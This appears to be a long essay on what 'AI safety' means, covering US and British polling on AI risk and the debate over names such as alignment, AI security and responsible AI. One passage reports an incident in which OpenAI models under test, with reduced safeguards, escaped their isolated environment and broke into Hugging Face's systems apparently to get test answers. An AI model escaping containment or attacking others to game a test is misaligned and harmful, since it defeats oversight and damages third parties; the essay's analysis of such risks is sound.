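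Most of this would have fitted into the Bletchley summit. The risk of AI that improves itself beyond human direction is close to the "intelligence explosion" that Yudkowsky wrote about in 2010, when few people outside a small group had heard of AI safety. But "control" has some advantages for a politician. It is hard to confuse with content moderation and has no particular link with effective altruism. It also makes clear who should be in charge, which "safety" and "security" leave open. Burnham still has to get the United States, China and the other members to agree on what it means, and the Chinese text will need a word for it.

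"Safety" has lasted longer in American state politics. Illinois called its 2026 law on frontier models the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and the "S" in New York's RAISE Act stands for "Safety". Newspapers also keep using the word. The Associated Press report on CAISSI appeared under a headline about the "U.S. center for AI safety", although CAISSI's full name doesn't include "safety".

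## What the public means by safe AI

Most Americans distrusted AI well before the Trump administration began its campaign against the people who warn about it. The American polling company Civiqs conducted 10,890 online interviews between April and August 2025 for *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025). When asked whether they generally trust AI technology to be safe, 19% of respondents said they did, 65% said they did not, and the rest were unsure. Fewer than 1% trusted it completely.

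Distrust varied little by party, with 66% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 68% of independents not trusting AI to be safe. The gap between women (70%) and men (61%) was wider. More people trusted AI to be helpful (33%) than to be safe, so some must expect it to be useful without trusting it to be safe.

### Eleven kinds of unsafe AI

Civiqs also asked, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and collected 4,565 answers in people's own words. Staff sorted the answers into categories with the help of AI.

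| Main concern | Share | Typical worry |
|---|---|---|
| False output | 21% | Chatbots invent facts and sources, and people believe them. |
| Malicious use | 14% | Scammers, hackers and propagandists use AI to do harm. |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% | Companies chase profit and nobody checks what they do. |
| Dependence | 11% | People stop thinking for themselves, or replace friends with chatbots. |
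| Job losses and economic effects | 9% | Employers use AI to replace workers. |
| Deepfakes and impersonation | 8% | Fake voices and videos fool people. |
| Autonomous AI | 8% | AI escapes human control, as in the *Terminator* films. |
| Privacy | 7% | AI companies collect and expose personal information. |
| Bias | 7% | Programmers' politics or flawed data slant the answers. |
| Environment | 2% | Data centres use too much electricity and water. |
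| Education | 1% | Students use AI to cheat. |

Only 8% of people wrote mainly about AI that escapes human control, which many AI safety researchers worry about most. The largest group wrote about false answers. A safety engineer might call these a reliability problem, and a safety problem only when somebody relies on one, for example to choose a dose of medicine. Job losses were the main reason 9% of people gave for calling AI unsafe, though Albergotti thought it absurd for a safety agency to deal with layoffs. Offensive answers, which companies' content rules are meant to prevent, have no category of their own.

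The public also uses "bias" differently from researchers in AI ethics, who usually mean that a system treats some groups of people worse than others. Civiqs found that people mostly suspected chatbots of pushing a political view, and that people on both the left and the right made this complaint.

The list is about as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception. But the question invites people to write down anything they dislike about AI. One answer listed under the environment began, "It's not that I'm concerned about the safety". Some people who wrote about jobs or cheating may not have thought of these as safety problems either.

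### What a single category hides

Civiqs counted each person only under the concern they expressed most strongly. If someone wrote that chatbots make things up, that criminals use them to imitate people's voices, and that chatbots might turn on us one day, but the complaint about false answers was the strongest, that person would not be counted in the 8%. The 8% is the share whose main worry is autonomous AI, and the share who worry about it at all could be much higher.

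The shares in the table add up to 100% because Civiqs left out people who were confused by the question or didn't think AI was unsafe. They are shares of the people who named a concern, not of all Americans.

The ranking also depends on how the pollster defines the categories. Most people who fear a fake voice presumably fear the fraudster who uses it, so the pollster could have counted deepfakes as malicious use. The combined category would have had 22%, slightly more than false output.

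### Why other polls find much more fear of extinction

Polls that mention extinction get far larger numbers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,064 American adults that *Politico* commissioned in mid-September 2026. In that survey, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

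Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. An open question measures what comes to mind first, whereas it is easy to agree that extinction would be worrying once a prompted question has raised the idea. Concern may well have grown too since 2025, as AI became more capable and the heads of AI companies called for slower development.

Far fewer people pick AI when asked to name their priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

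| What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Name their two top political issues (Jain) | 6% named AI, for any reason |
| Describe how AI is unsafe (Civiqs) | 8% wrote mainly about autonomous AI |
| Decide whether AI is likely to cause extinction (Jain) | 27% thought it likely |
| Rate the risk that AI will destroy humanity (The Express Tribune) | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| Say how much a threat to human survival concerns them (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% were at least somewhat concerned |

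One person could sincerely be on the worried side of the last two rows and the unworried side of the first three. For example, a nurse might think there is a moderate risk of extinction from AI, which concerns her even though she doesn't think it likely. When someone asks her what is unsafe about AI, she thinks of the chatbot that invented a drug interaction last week, and when she votes, she decides based on the price of food. She still cares about extinction, but she may doubt that her vote can do much about it, or she may have more urgent bills.

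A prompted question can also make people look less worried than they are. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In an early survey, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up in which new respondents explained their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems were more important, 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Only 9% said AI would stay under human control. Some who objected to the comparison with nuclear war still thought AI was dangerous, so people who disagreed with the statement had quite different opinions of how safe AI is.

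The options a poll offers matter just as much when the subject is policy. When *Politico* offered a choice between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaigner for a pause would quote the first poll and an opponent would quote the other two, although public opinion may have been much the same in all three.

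Some findings are the same for both kinds of question. When the Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI doing so. Malicious use also ranked ahead of autonomous AI in the open answers to Civiqs. People also consistently think AI is developing too quickly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said so in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

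### A party gap on extinction, but less of one on rules

Fear of extinction has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

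The administration's attacks might explain why conservatives didn't become more worried when liberals did, and they might also have made liberals more worried. But two measurements three years apart can't show when liberals' worry grew, and for some of them it probably grew before the attacks began. Trump had called the risk a hoax, but a clear majority of his voters still saw it as a risk.

Most Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The share was 65% in a survey of 1,330 adult citizens that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania ran in February and March. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative it offered. They also wanted companies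 to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

This support is easy to overinterpret. Someone who backs "safety standards" may be hoping for fewer invented facts and fake voices, while the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with catastrophes. A politician could cite 86% support for such a law, even though the law would do little about most of the problems people described to Civiqs.

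### What people picture when they hear "AI"

People asked about AI may not have the same technology in mind. In October 2025, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* used a question from an existing poll to ask 500 American adults whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of chatbots such as ChatGPT, but others had pictured search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

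Respondents' opinions of AI depended more on whether they had considered its effects on society than on which product they pictured. About 64% had considered only its effects on individuals, and of these, 62% agreed that AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Of the other 36%, who had considered effects on society such as lost jobs, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that the frame people use determines their answer. That goes too far, because the interviewer asked people for their thoughts after they had answered, and somebody who already disliked AI might have brought up unemployment to justify the answer. Second Raven is also promoting its own interview method, and its result doesn't match the original poll very well. In that poll, the market research company Ipsos found 42% on one side and 41% on the other. Still, the study is a useful warning about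 the word "safe", because a person who takes it to mean "safe for me to use" and a person who takes it to mean "safe for society" could disagree in a poll without disagreeing about any fact.

### Fairness and safety in Britain

The British public seems just as keen on caution. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 adults, and 89% didn't want companies to release AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down" (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). Parker argues for stronger regulation and works at the institute, which had asked for a broad definition of safety at the time of the Bletchley summit. People also tend to agree with agree-or-disagree statements, but only 38% in this poll thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

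Fairness got slightly more support than safety. TechRound reports that 91% thought AI systems must treat people fairly, and that people put both fairness and safety ahead of economic gains or faster development. The poll doesn't show whether they think of fairness as part of safety. If they do, Britain's decision to leave bias out of its AI Security Institute's work removed something the public wanted from a safety institute. If they don't, the public might accept the decision as long as another body does that work.

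What the 89% figure means also depends on what counts as proof. Even SMIRK, the simulated braking system, missed some pedestrians in tests, and nobody can prove that a general-purpose chatbot is safe in every use. Some of the 89% might accept serious testing, while others would probably expect a guarantee that no engineer could give. Parker gives a better idea of the oversight they want: 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and 89% wanted regulators or the government to be able to halt the use of a harmful product.

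Demand for rules seems to have grown. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) describes a larger survey of 3,513 people, carried out with the Alan Turing Institute, in which 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The figure was 62% in the previous survey, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Many people in Britain also distrust those who would write the rules. In the late 2025 poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology industry's needs ahead of the public's.

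### A test of 18 messages

Campaigners want to know which warnings make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they describe themselves as members of the AI safety community who want the public to demand rules on AI. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

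They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. People therefore saw each message three or four times on average. In the simplest way of scoring such a test, a message that appears $n$ times, and that people choose as best $b$ times and as worst $w$ times, gets

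$$\text{score} = \frac{b - w}{n}$$

If a message appears 3,500 times and people call it the best 1,400 times and the worst 700 times, it scores 0.2. The method stops people from rating everything highly. But people choose one "best" and one "worst" in every question, so the scores average about zero, and some messages have to score below zero however persuasive the 18 are as a group.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons did moderately well, and existential risk came last. In the detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says it did worst "across all demographics".

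Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. All three are plausible, but the test didn't check why people chose the messages they did. Wording also affected the results. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so better-written ones about extinction might have scored higher.

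The test also measured what people found compelling, not whether they later signed a petition. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought they were responsible for retraining themselves. Fear of losing a job may therefore get more attention than fear of extinction without producing much more political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday worries will create demand for rules on AI risk in general, including catastrophic risk. That is fair if the rules also deal with the everyday worries, but a person who joins a campaign to protect jobs and gets a law on biological weapons instead might reasonably feel misled.

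### When a real incident replaced the warnings

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of focus groups that the research company Engagious held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women took part in "dial tests", turning a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a message. The summary doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants.

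The first script based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The result makes sense given how little people trust these companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. The *Politico* poll found that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

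The second script replaced the three men with a real event. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. All the evidence suggested that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

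Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like guesswork in July now seemed real, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". People mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. But the script had acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, so these references aren't good evidence of what participants would have thought of unprompted.

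The incident was a better example of models pursuing a narrow goal than of a machine rebellion. Models that break into a company to get the answers to a test are similar to the cleaning robot that switches off its vision to avoid seeing a mess. The incident was both a safety failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, still used the older term, AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

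The focus groups are weaker evidence about Americans in general than the survey of 1,063 people. Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as replacing a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanising. More news about the incident had also come out by August. The optimistic script that Engagious tested as the opposing case did badly, but real opponents might have written a better one.

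The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages about extinction before the Hugging Face incident, while Engagious started with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the incident before raising catastrophe. Both found that people respond to something concrete. By August 2026, campaigners could use the incident as a concrete example when talking about AI escaping control.

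People may not need to believe in catastrophic risk to support rules against it. In the first round, participants favoured all six policies Engagious described, including a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently.

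### Asking about the words themselves

Civiqs came close to asking what "AI safety" means, but people's reasons for calling AI unsafe don't show how they would define the field. Someone might call AI unsafe because chatbots get facts wrong and still assume that "AI safety researchers" work on killer robots.

A pilot survey by the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate social issues, suggests a way to ask people what they mean by a term. In the survey, reported in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people first defined "AI" in their own words. They then answered nine questions about what AI can do, read one of five definitions and answered the same questions again. Their own definitions had four main themes: a machine that imitates human intelligence, something that humans create, computation, and a conscious or independent being. After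 reading a definition, 21% said their understanding had changed.

A survey about "AI safety" could work in a similar order:

1. Ask people what they think someone who works on AI safety does all day, before giving them any definition or example.
2. Show them cases such as a self-driving car crash, a biased hiring tool, a chatbot that won't tell a joke and a system that escapes human control, and let them choose as many as they think belong to AI safety.
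3. Describe the same government institute to everyone, but mention "AI safety" to only half of them, and compare how many would fund it.

The first set of answers would show what people think of when they hear the phrase, the second how broadly they are willing to apply it, and the third whether it wins or loses support.

Many people may never have heard of effective altruism, so the survey would need an extra step. It could ask respondents which movements they recognise from a list, and include an invented one to identify people who claim to recognise names they don't know. If only a tenth of 2,000 respondents really knew of effective altruism, the estimate of their opinions would be based on 200 people, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Everyone else would be reacting to the words "effective" and "altruism", or to what the interviewer had just told them.

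## Whether another name would be better

Without surveys of that kind, people who want to rename the field have to argue from experience. A good name would pass four tests:

- **Scope.** People who hear it can tell roughly which work belongs to the field.
- **Clarity.** Strangers understand it without a lecture.
- **Resistance to capture.** Opponents can't easily turn it into an accusation, and companies can't easily apply it to work they would do anyway.
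- **Neutrality.** Using it doesn't commit anyone to a view on how likely disaster is, or whose fault it would be.

The tests for a good name conflict. People already use "safety" for many things, which makes it both easy to understand and easy to stretch. The rival names also cover different work, so anyone who accepts Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition will reject a name that covers only extinction risk, however good it sounds.

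| Name | Scope | Clarity | Resistance to capture | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Poor. It covers car crashes and extinction. | Good, though people picture different harms. | Poor. Politicians link it to censorship, and companies to content rules. | Fair. It can suggest that avoiding harm is the only aim. |
| Alignment | Fair. It fits work on a model's goals but not work on laws or misuse. | Poor. Most people have to ask what is aligned with what. | Poor. Companies use it for making a product follow instructions. | Poor. It suggests that the right goals would be enough. |
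| AGI safety | Fair. It leaves out driverless cars, but people disagree about what counts as AGI. | Fair. "Safety" is familiar and "AGI" is not. | Fair. A company can deny that its product is AGI. | Fair. It assumes that AGI is the thing to worry about. |
| AI existential safety | Good for extinction, less clear for other catastrophes. | Poor. "Existential" sounds like philosophy. | Fair. People tend to shorten it to "AI safety". | Good. Someone can study a risk and think it small. |
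| AI security | Good for attacks and theft, poor for accidents. | Good. | Poor. Governments can use it to justify secrecy. | Poor. It suggests that every harm has an enemy behind it. |
| Responsible AI | Poor. Almost any decent conduct qualifies. | Fair. It sounds good but vague. | Poor. Any company can call itself responsible. | Poor. It places the fault with people who build or use applications. |
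| AI notkilleveryoneism | Very good for extinction, useless for anything else. | Good, after a second reading. | Mixed. Companies won't want it, but opponents can mock it. | Poor. It suggests that AI will kill everyone unless somebody stops it. |

### "AGI safety" and the useless machine

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives three reasons in *Branding* for preferring "AGI safety" to "AI alignment". First, engineers, officials and military leaders already know what safety is and approve of it, while "alignment" means nothing to most people at first. Second, the field needs a name that covers work beyond a model's values, such as confining a system or forecasting when AGI will arrive. Third, even "value alignment" can mislead. If love is a human value, people might expect an AGI with human values to fall in love, when we would want it to help people fall in love.

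One reader replied that, according to a friend who had visited Washington, military leaders dislike the word "safety" because they are interested in weapons. This account is second-hand, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has used the word in the names of two programmes, Safe Genes and Safe Autonomy. Another reader thought officers might welcome "safety" if it reminded them of gun-handling lessons, but not if it reminded them of a campaign to ban guns. In the second case, this reader would say "control" instead.

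Adding "AGI" to the name would make clear that the field isn't about driverless cars, but the name's meaning would shift whenever the meaning of "AGI" did. Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" showed how quickly a term for the most advanced systems can come to include a program that recommends films.

Some researchers object to any name containing "safety", because the word suggests that a harmless but useless machine, such as a computer that is never switched on, would be a success. The forum post that adopted Yudkowsky's 50% threshold makes this objection, and describes the real aim as a very good long-term future, of which safety is only a part.

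The complaint is right about the definition, since an engineer would agree that a grounded aircraft can't crash. But aviation safety specialists don't try to ground every flight, and AI companies have to sell something useful. People who measure only harm are more likely to make the mistake, such as testers who count every refusal as a success, even when the request was for an innocent joke.

### Names that mention extinction

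Andrew Critch argued for the name "AI existential safety" in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He said people had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing extinction, and that this led them to say things like "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety", which he had heard many times. The longer name lets people who work on preventing extinction say so, and leaves "AI safety" for everyone else to use.

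Critch also thinks "safety" usually refers to sudden harm in a particular place, like a car accident. Humanity could instead die out over several years, through the combined effects of many companies and governments. Preventing that would be partly a matter of ethics, which he describes as principles that stop many agents from messing things up for each other.

The longer name, "AI existential safety", still has more than one meaning. Definitions differ, for example, on whether it covers a case where AI helps a dictator rule the world forever but everybody survives. This wouldn't count as Critch used "existential" in the interview, where he meant only threats to the existence of the human species. It probably would count under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023), which also covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *From Turing's Speculations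 to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) includes risks that matter morally at least as much as extinction, so the answer depends on how bad the dictatorship would be. The blog post *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021) reports that Critch has used that wording too.

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is partly a joke, but Yudkowsky also wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. This name is too specific to cover loans. MIRI (2023) used it on its website alongside the more common term, as "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)".

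It is a poor choice for a researcher who puts the risk at 5%, or who fears a dictator more than extinction. A minister would also find it hard to say in Parliament.

### Ng's case for "responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, would drop the word "safety". His letter *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* came out in the newsletter The Batch (2025) the day after Vance's speech in Paris. Ng wants to stop harmful applications, such as deepfake pornography and unsafe medical diagnoses, but he thinks AI itself, as a general-purpose technology, is neither safe nor unsafe. He compares "AI safety" to "laptop safety". People can use the same model of laptop to write a novel or to rob pensioners, so the harm depends on the use. He prefers "responsible AI" because it reminds people that they have a duty not to build or encourage harmful uses.

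Ng admits that some products are unsafe because of how they were built. His example is an aeroplane that is likely to have an accident even with a skilled and attentive pilot. A fair test for AI, then, is whether a model can cause serious trouble even when its users are careful and mean well.

An AI model can cause harm that its users didn't ask for. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, for example, although nobody had told them to attack another company. The way people used them did contribute, since OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. Ng's description of laptops isn't quite right either, because a battery can catch fire whatever the laptop is being used for.

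Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of his argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, which is mainly about misuse. A phishing email tells someone to open an attachment before an urgent deadline, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore also have to refuse to write honest emails like these. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on defences elsewhere, such as software that scans incoming mail.

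They allow for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make whatever the user intends. They also say their argument is weaker for accidents and reward hacking. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it. That seems right, and it is a reason not to give the field a name that implies safety depends on only one of them.

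The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* uses a lighter example to make Dobbe's point that safety belongs to the whole system. If a system can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", it doesn't matter for safety how clever the AI inside is.

The term "responsible AI" has also met political opposition. A few weeks after Ng's letter, NIST told scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

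### "AI security" already has a meaning

The best argument for "AI security" is that specialists agree on what it means. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) found that experts all used the term to mean protecting models from outside threats, but disagreed about what "AI safety" means. "Security" also sounds serious to governments, and people who work in security are used to planning for an opponent who looks for gaps, which would be useful against a model that tries to get around its restrictions.

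The agreed meaning of "AI security" is also the problem, because it leaves out harm that nobody intends. People working on other problems already use the name, too. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a LessWrong post by a former national security worker, gives the example of malicious models that people upload to public sites, which run harmful code when someone installs them. Better protection for the leading AI companies wouldn't solve this. The post warns that if people come to use the term mainly in arguments about those companies and foreign rivals, such everyday problems may get less money.

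Calling something a security issue can also change who gets to deal with it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* explains a theory from international relations, in which a government that convinces people that their survival is threatened gains legitimacy for extraordinary measures. The threat doesn't have to be real. A government might use the term "AI security" to justify keeping test results secret. Some extraordinary measures might be justified if AI really could kill everyone, but whoever proposes them should have to argue for them.

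### What happened to "alignment"

The general argument against renaming is that a new name would soon attract the same disputes, because the underlying disagreements are about risks, money and power. Newcomers would also have to learn that two names refer to much the same work. The Center for AI Policy disliked what the new name of Britain's AI Security Institute left out, but still thought nomenclature wasn't worth spending time on.

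"Alignment" is a good test of this argument, because researchers adopted it partly to escape the vagueness of "safety". According to Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the word originally referred to the hard technical problem of making an AI system that people can trust not to act against them. Most AI researchers ignored the problem until OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next piece of text. It could translate "apple" into French if a user typed a list of fruit with translations and left the last one blank, but it didn't reliably follow a plain instruction. Alignment techniques turned models like this into products, so the word became popular.

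The word "alignment" has also changed its meaning. Krueger says that it had meant getting a model to *want* to do what we want, but researchers began to use it for getting a language model to do what we want. A model that gets a sum wrong because it can't do arithmetic has an alignment problem only in the newer sense.

By 2024 "alignment" had many more meanings. *The problem with the word 'alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024) lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem", including preventing a takeover, making models reliable at tasks and producing good effects on society. One researcher might count better instruction-following as progress on alignment, while another dismisses the same work as ordinary product development with a safety label. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* reports informal Twitter polls in which people split about evenly over whether alignment means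 making AI do what its developer or user intends, or giving it good goals. An AI that did what a terrorist user intended would be aligned only in the first sense.

*What is AI alignment?* (Jones, 2024), a definition for BlueDot Impact's course, gives as examples of misalignment generated images that reinforce stereotypes and ones that are "unrealistically diverse". These are reasonable examples if the developer intended neither, but they bring into "alignment" the same dispute about image generators that had made "safety" so contentious.

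Krueger thinks the confusions about "alignment" all make AI look safer than it is. When a company says its model is aligned, it may mean only that its staff haven't noticed anything wrong. The methods that worked on that model may also fail on a much more capable one.

Solving alignment might not be enough anyway, as Critch argued in the 2020 interview. He compared the problem to pollution, where each person gains from driving and everyone shares the dirty air. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Each AI finds a shortcut that earns its owner $1 million but does $2 million of damage, spread equally among all the companies. A company that takes the shortcut bears only $2,000 of the damage it causes, so it comes out ahead. If all of them take it, each company's result is

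$$\$1\text{m} - \frac{1{,}000 \times \$2\text{m}}{1{,}000} = -\$1\text{m}$$

Every AI is aligned with its owner, and every owner is $1 million worse off.

So the argument against renaming was right about the meaning of "alignment", which became about as disputed as that of "safety", but less right about the word's reputation. The Trump administration has attacked "safety" and effective altruism much more than "alignment", and the researcher who told Krueger that he did alignment, not safety, evidently found the word respectable. "Alignment" may have been attacked less partly because few voters know the word, and if so, it would lose that protection as the public name of the field.

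A new name also wouldn't help much against opponents who dislike the work itself. The National (2026) reports that NIST's AI Safety Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium to reflect wider goals that include AI innovation and adoption. The government wanted to change the group's work and would probably have renamed it whatever its original name.

These are good reasons to keep "AI safety" as the name of the whole field, with "AI existential safety" for the part that deals with extinction. Krueger, who has complained about both main names, thinks the confusion over "safety" has done less damage than the confusion over "alignment".

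### Saying which risk

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, gave Albergotti a simpler suggestion: "If you’re talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." A phrase like "biased hiring decisions" or "loss-of-control risk" describes one specific problem, which no name for a whole field can do.

More specific names would make claims about AI risk easier to challenge. Someone who says that "AI safety is exaggerated" might mean biased hiring decisions or loss of control, which need different experts and different evidence. To check a claim about hiring bias, people can give a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, compare the scores, and ask the employer to explain any gap. To check a claim that loss-of-control risk is exaggerated, they can test whether a model gets around monitoring or resists being switched off, and ask whether its developer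 could stop it.

Broad categories don't show which problems a commitment covers. Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* summarises the International AI Safety Report's three main types of risk as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malfunctions" includes both discrimination and loss of control, so a government could keep a promise to spend more on malfunctions while spending nothing on one of those two problems.

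Specific words can attract opponents too. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk. But readers can see which subjects the administration wanted to remove, whereas when an institute drops the word "safety", outsiders have to work out which of its projects will stop.
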